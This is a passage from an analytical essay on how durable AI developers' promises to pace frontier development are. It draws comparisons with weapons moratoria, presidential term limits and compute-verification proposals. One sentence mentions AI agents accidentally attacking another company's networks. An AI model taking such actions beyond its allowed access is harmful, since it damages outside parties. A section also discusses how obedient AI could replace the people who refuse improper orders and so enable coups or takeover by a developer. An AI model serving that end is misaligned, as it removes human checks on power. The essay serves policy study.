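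On 12 September, the heads of four rival developers endorsed the idea within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

| Leader | What he said that day | What he promised for his company |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace" at which AI improves | Embedded evaluators immediately, and common limits only in coordination with others |
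| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei's essay points to "the right path forward", but "the details need working through" | Nothing |

Amodei's plan has three steps. Embedded evaluators come first, because they would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping any later promise to slow down. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking alone. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

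He added that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. Otherwise, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the lead were six months, American developers could delay by six months in total, whether in one pause or several. The promise therefore depends on an estimate of the lead, which the companies are well placed to influence because they know most about their own unreleased models.

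The second step also has a legal obstacle. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to build weaker models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

That support did not come quickly. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and on 14 September called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they only wanted rules that favoured them.

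A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, so Sacks's challenge misses the point of a conditional promise. But outsiders can't tell that developer from one that would never slow down, because both behave the same way until the others agree. Grech points out that Musk gave up nothing by endorsing the idea. Altman gave a more concrete sign of sincerity when he also said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026.

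A joint slowdown might also suit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. If all developers slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so the others have reason to be suspicious of the terms even if they agree about the danger.

### A standards body without a government behind it

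Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a common standards body before Amodei's essay. Rubio-Licht traces the talks to an essay Hassabis published in July (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

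Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to do so by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce these standards. They first wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

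One model for an AI standards authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Without these features, an AI standards authority could lose a member whenever its rules became burdensome. The remaining members would then face a careless rival, which is the problem they had set up the authority to address.

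Evaluators have a similar weakness. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Among other things, she wants companies to be required to fix the problems that evaluators find.

### What had followed by December

The companies made the most progress on embedded evaluators, the part of the September statements they could carry out alone. By the end of November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had started a pilot. OpenAI had also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to admit such evaluators. Amodei notes that the Accord encourages similar steps across the industry.

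In mid-September, Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Each company would also have to show its newest work to its competitors.

Each company still decided for itself whether to delay. When Anthropic postponed a training run in November, it did not wait for its rivals to do the same.

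Amodei now wants legislation to require what the companies have not agreed to do voluntarily. In his second essay, he proposes five elements for a federal law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Congress had not passed such a law by then, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

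*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of this but criticises the strategy behind it. Amodei argues that a leading developer can get its rivals to adopt safer practices by setting an example. Mowshowitz replies that it also leads them to build powerful AI faster, and that the practices it spreads are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that a developer in the lead speeds up the field.

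### How states have kept promises about weapons

States have faced the same choice for much longer, with higher stakes and no court above them that could reliably enforce a promise.

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union tested twice more that November, but then none of the three tested again for almost three years. The halt rested on parallel statements, not a treaty. It weakened at the end of 1959, when President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

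The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever built.

Both sides could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, so neither could cheat for long unnoticed. But nobody outside the Soviet Union could see it preparing a long series of tests, and the preparation gave it a head start. President Kennedy said in 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The treaty that the three countries signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because the countries could not agree on inspections, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

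On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, largely because his government thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. In the payoff table's terms, holding back alone was not the worst outcome for the United States.

The renunciation helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president,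 Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their work better. Nixon's promise was honest, but nobody could check it, so it failed to reassure the other side and may even have given it an excuse.

The newest case is a promise not to test missiles by destroying satellites. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites in such a test, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The United States made the promise in April 2022, and more than 30 other countries followed. In December 2022, 155 countries supported a UN resolution calling for the same commitment. But China, Russia and India, the only countries besides the United States to have carried out such tests, did not make the promise.

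The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, it kept missiles that could do so again, and it depends heavily on satellites that debris could hit. A breach would also be obvious within hours. The pledge is a good example of a promise that can survive even if a country's main rivals don't join, but it provides little evidence about whether promises would last for a technology that governments expect to decide who is strongest.

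Training an advanced AI model is harder to detect than a nuclear test because it happens inside ordinary-looking buildings and causes no explosion. In that respect it resembles work on biological weapons. However, the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could in principle detect.

### What states have promised about AI

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first statement of its kind by the two countries' leaders. Both governments probably give up little by keeping that promise, since few leaders would want to hand such a decision to a machine. The promise is also nearly impossible to verify, because a government would have to show a rival how its nuclear command system works, and could change the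 software after the inspectors left.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on other autonomous weapons doesn't ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain systems before the military develops or fields them. That review can be waived in an emergency. The Pentagon wrote the directive for itself and can rewrite it, much as a developer can rewrite its safety framework.

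During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the agreement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms it from the Chinese side. The two countries also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

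Before that round, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would exchange methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), so neither country has limited what it may build.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds much broader than the 2024 promise, but it rests on one official's account in an interview, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching a system on.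 A few months earlier, the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop limits that included a ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

The two governments are still competing over chips, which any limit on AI would depend on. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American chip restrictions around the time of the summit.

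Still, the incident channel could be useful even if the two sides agreed to no limits. If one side's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's networks, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel is also easy to keep open, and each side would know at once if the other stopped answering.

### How a verified halt might work

The most detailed plans for a binding agreement try to verify computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming much more capable, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and think current methods are not on track to make such AI safe.

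Their plan sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the limit, and SB 53 covers only developers that use a hundred times the limit. People could keep using existing models. A low limit gives inspectors more time to catch a country that cheats, because it would start far behind the most advanced models and even further from a decisive lead.

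To enforce the limits, the coalition would first find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for them using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

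Inspectors in the monitored facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later do some of the checking.

By a rough calculation, 16 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so one hidden cluster of that size is not much of a threat. But they would reach the lower limit in about 18 days, so the 16-chip rule can't stop people from running medium-sized experiments without approval. Someone who linked many small clusters could go further.

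Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing, so models trained within the limit become more capable each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can do this research without a large building or much electricity. It would also let governments decide which research is forbidden.

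The proposal lists other drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. The agreement would also harm the industry and financial markets, and could create new opportunities for authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that careful developers can reduce it as they go, would judge the tradeoff differently, as Amodei does in rejecting a halt.

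An agreement would also have to cover almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They expect most countries to join under pressure from the two largest powers, with sanctions for those that refuse. They acknowledge that the political will for an agreement did not exist when they wrote.

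Even if an agreement is verified, the parties it constrains could amend it. Under the proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement and can change its limits. Only a small number of parties would need to approve a change, so that the coalition can respond quickly if a limit turns out to be too high. This would also let the United States and China, which have the most to gain from a higher limit, raise it together.

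## Where does the comparison with presidents break down?

Most of the differences between presidents and AI developers suggest that developers' promises will be less durable than term limits. Two differences suggest the opposite: developers are weaker than the state, and they usually have to keep dealing with the people they let down. Advanced AI could weaken the limits on both presidents and developers by replacing the people who now enforce them.

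### Why a threshold is weaker than a date

A presidential term ends on a date that anyone can look up, but whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is a judgment, usually made by its developer.

In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes an experiment that would come close to settling the question for biological weapons. Researchers would give novices basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless pathogen or, more often, questions about biology. These tasks are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be.

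This uncertainty lets the developer decide in its own favour just as the promise starts to work against its interests. A president can dispute what a limit means, as Zimbabwe's government did with its no-benefit rule, but he can't dispute whether 2028 has arrived. This makes pause commitments much less durable than term limits. The uncertainty matters far less for promises with a deadline, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December.

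### Rivals, and limits people choose for themselves

A president's rivals gain when he leaves, but the same limit will apply to whichever of them replaces him. Ginsburg and colleagues argue that this helps prevent conflict, since challengers who know they will get a turn in office have less reason to seize power. A developer that pauses, by contrast, may lose ground to a competitor that has made no commitment.

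Karnofsky goes further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubting that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If some developers prefer the race, a promise to hold back if they do the same will not persuade them.

Most presidents also had their limits imposed on them, while developers chose theirs. Members of the US Congress are a closer parallel, because many candidates in the 1990s promised to leave after a set number of terms. The Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that states could not impose such limits on their members of Congress, so keeping a pledge was, as Roll Call's *Promises to Keep* (2005) puts it, "entirely within the Member's power".

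PR Watch's *Remember Those Term-Limit Pledges?* reports that slightly more than half of the members of Congress whose pledges came due in the first ten years after the 1994 campaign kept them. Another ten were due to leave in 2006, and all of them ran again. Some accounts put the share who kept their word much lower. About two-thirds of presidents who reached their term limits since 2000 left without trying to stay. The jobs are too different for an exact comparison, but these figures give no reason to think that people keep limits better when they choose them.

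Members of Congress who wanted to stay also had an argument that AI developers would recognise. *Time to Put Limits on Term Limits for Congress* compares leaving while others stay to "unilateral disarmament while our enemies keep their weapons". A member who left gave up seniority to colleagues who had not promised to leave.

Some members kept their word even when it meant giving up power. Tillie Fowler of Florida left in 2000, when she was fifth in the House Republican leadership and, according to Reason (2005), the most powerful woman in Congress. But Fowler had made her promise herself, while a company's promise can pass to people who never made it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who advocated dropping many of Anthropic's commitments, was not at the company when it made them.

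### Who can see a breach, and who can punish it

Citizens can see whether a president has left office, and they can strike or protest if he hasn't. Few outsiders can see what an AI developer is training or what its tests have found. Sometimes the developer can't see a breach either. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data. A military customer could then break a limit on how it uses a model without the developer finding out. Promises are less durable when breaches are this hard to detect, because nobody can punish a breach they don't know about.

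The state's power over companies can make a developer's promise more durable than a president's. President Tandja of Niger replaced the court that ruled against him, which no company's chief executive can do. A government can sue, tax or regulate a developer, or ban a product. But this makes a promise more durable only if the government wants the developer to keep it. California sued OpenAI over alleged carelessness, while the Pentagon cut Anthropic off for refusing to loosen its limits.

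Developers also have more reason than presidents to protect their reputations. A president who can never return to office has little further use for his opponents' trust, whereas a company that breaks a promise must still recruit staff, keep customers and deal with regulators. This should make a company's promises more durable, unless it expects to gain such a decisive lead that it will no longer need anyone's trust.

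### How little the AI record can show

Developers published their first safety frameworks in late 2023, so their record covers about three years. The cases are also not independent. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these frameworks, privately encouraged companies to adopt them, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. The companies also watch and copy each other.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. If each decided independently, and the true chance of a developer retreating within three years was 47 percent, all four would still retreat about one time in twenty, so four out of four doesn't rule out a rate that low. If the other three simply followed the first, there is only one independent case, and even a true rate of 5 percent would produce it one time in twenty. Any estimate of how durable these promises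 are should therefore come with a wide margin of error.

### When AI replaces the people who can refuse

Presidents who failed to escape their limits were usually stopped by other people's refusal to cooperate. In Zambia, legislators from Chiluba's own party pledged to oppose a third term, and in Burkina Faso the army would not save Compaoré. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was also necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of weapons would leave room for this kind of disobedience.

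Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. In its report on coups, Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI can do their jobs and obeys only him, he no longer needs their consent. Strikes lose their force because AI can replace the strikers. He can eventually replace his own supporters too, so they can't restrain him either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about dictators. A leader would not have to automate the whole army first, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

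Forethought thinks the same reasoning applies to companies, though it worries more about governments because they control the police and the army. As an invented example, suppose a developer needs 50 people to train a model in secret breach of its promise, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does so is 92 percent. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance falls to 23 percent. AI workers that sometimes refused would not necessarily restore the protection, because copies of one model are likely to react in much the same way rather than independently.

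One reply is that developers can train AI to refuse improper orders, as Forethought's proposed rules would require. AI could also be easier to supervise than people, because it creates records that other systems can check. But someone has to decide what the AI should refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a crisis rushes to deploy robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Similarly, a company's leaders can retrain AI engineers that refuse an order, which they can't do to human engineers.

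Forethought's argument depends on AI that is more capable and more widely deployed than today's, and developers still need their staff. But OpenAI has predicted that AI might fully automate AI research within 18 months. If it does, promises that depend on employees to object, resign or report a breach would weaken just as models became capable enough to cross the most serious thresholds. In Karnofsky's best example of a promise that worked, fear of embarrassment got many teams to strengthen Anthropic's safeguards, so that promise also depended on employees.

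A developer that wants its promise to survive automation should therefore give outsiders control over something it needs, while its employees can still insist that it do so. For example, its computing supplier could refuse to start a large training run without an outside body's approval. This would solve only part of the problem, because a regulator that replaced its officials with obedient AI could be captured in the same way.

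### Should a promise be hard to change?

The best argument for making commitments easy to revise is that developers knew too little when they wrote them. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of the day could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A mistaken rule can also misdirect effort. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he worries that Anthropic's old policy led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights and neglect more ordinary security work.

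Karnofsky adds that if companies can never loosen a promise without disgrace, they will promise less. He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to treat it as permanent. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and thinks people should judge each revision on its merits.

Research on term limits offers some support for revision. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest treating a term limit as a default rule, which applies unless a leader has enough support to change it. In their example, being in office is worth 10 percentage points in an election, and a two-thirds vote in a referendum can lift the limit. A president with 62 percent support would win even without that advantage but has to leave, while one with 70 percent can stay. Voters can therefore keep a leader they overwhelmingly want, but an ordinary majority isn't enough.

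Some real term extensions fit this description. Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil had the constitution amended to allow him a second term, served it, and handed power to the opposition. Ginsburg and colleagues also cite research by John Carey, who found that Latin American presidents who negotiated an extension with their opponents accepted new limits on their power in return. Extensions that presidents won by referendum were less likely to come with effective limits.

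A term limit that is too rigid can itself cause a crisis. Honduras's constitution removed from office anyone who proposed changing its one-term limit. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya proposed a vote on whether to hold a referendum on revising the constitution, and soldiers took him out of the country. He pointed out that voters would have elected his successor on the same day as the referendum, so he would not have benefited.

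But the default-rule argument works only if the change needs approval from many people who are mostly independent of the person it benefits. A company's board is a poor substitute for two-thirds of a country's voters. People also change their minds about limits once they hold power. Simón Bolívar warned that nothing was more dangerous than leaving one citizen in power for a long time, then reversed his position when he took office.

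Others may also have relied on the promise. Employees had told one critic, who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to hold Anthropic to the promise. If a developer can withdraw such a promise whenever it has a plausible reason, the next one will reassure fewer people.

Enforcing a limit once may also make it stronger. Mass protests stopped a Costa Rican president from overstaying in 1889, and Ginsburg and colleagues find that only one president there has overstayed since, through a constitutional amendment in 1898. They see a similar pattern in the Philippines after protesters overthrew Marcos in 1986. Two countries are too few to prove that enforcement caused the later compliance, but they are some evidence that letting one violation pass makes later ones more likely.

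These arguments mostly concern different parts of a promise. Better evidence is a good reason to change how a developer measures danger, but a much weaker reason to change what the developer must do once it finds danger. A sensible design would make the tests fairly easy to update and the duty to stop hard to remove. The tests and the duty can't be separated completely, because a developer can escape the duty by choosing a test that its models will pass.

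### Telling a correction from an escape

Outsiders often can't judge whether a developer is right to revise a commitment, because the developer holds most of the evidence. They can more easily check how the developer made the change. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has faced this problem with presidents. Its paper *Abolishing limits on presidential re-election is a step back in democratic development* reports the view of its constitutional advisers, the Venice Commission, that an amendment prolonging a presidency should benefit only future presidents. The Council's parliamentary assembly objected to Russia's removal of Putin's term limits because the procedure was hasty, voters had to accept or reject very different changes together, and the incumbent benefited.

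These objections suggest four questions about a developer's revision, which can be applied to an invented company, Northgate. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 20 percent on a test of weapons knowledge. New research shows that people helped by models scoring 30 percent still fail at the laboratory work, so Northgate raises the threshold to 35 percent. It has just trained a model that scores 28 percent. Northgate publishes the new rule three months before releasing that model. In its changelog, it explains the new threshold but doesn't mention that it has also halved how often it runs the test.

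| Question | What a correction looks like | What Northgate did |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | People with no stake in the result must agree | Its board decided, after hearing from an outside reviewer who had no veto |
| Does the decider gain at once? | The looser rule applies only to later models | It can release its new model without the extra safeguards |
| Did notice come before the need? | The company proposes the change before it knows which model will benefit | It gave the public three months' notice, but it already knew the model's score |
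| Does the company list each change? | A marked-up copy shows every edit | It listed one change of two |

Northgate's revision looks like a way to avoid its commitment, even though its research may be sound. Northgate could fix this by letting the reviewer block the change, publishing a marked-up copy, and applying both changes only to models whose training has not yet begun. It would then have to wait for the current model's safeguards before releasing it. If the research is right, that delay is unnecessary, but it would show outsiders that Northgate did not change the rule to release that model.

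The questions can give the wrong answer. A company could follow a perfect procedure and still adopt a bad threshold, particularly if it chose a friendly reviewer. Independent reviewers are also hard to find. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. If a developer discovers that its old rule is dangerous, it should fix the rule without waiting for the next model. Changes that only tighten a rule can take effect immediately, because a developer has little to gain by rushing them.
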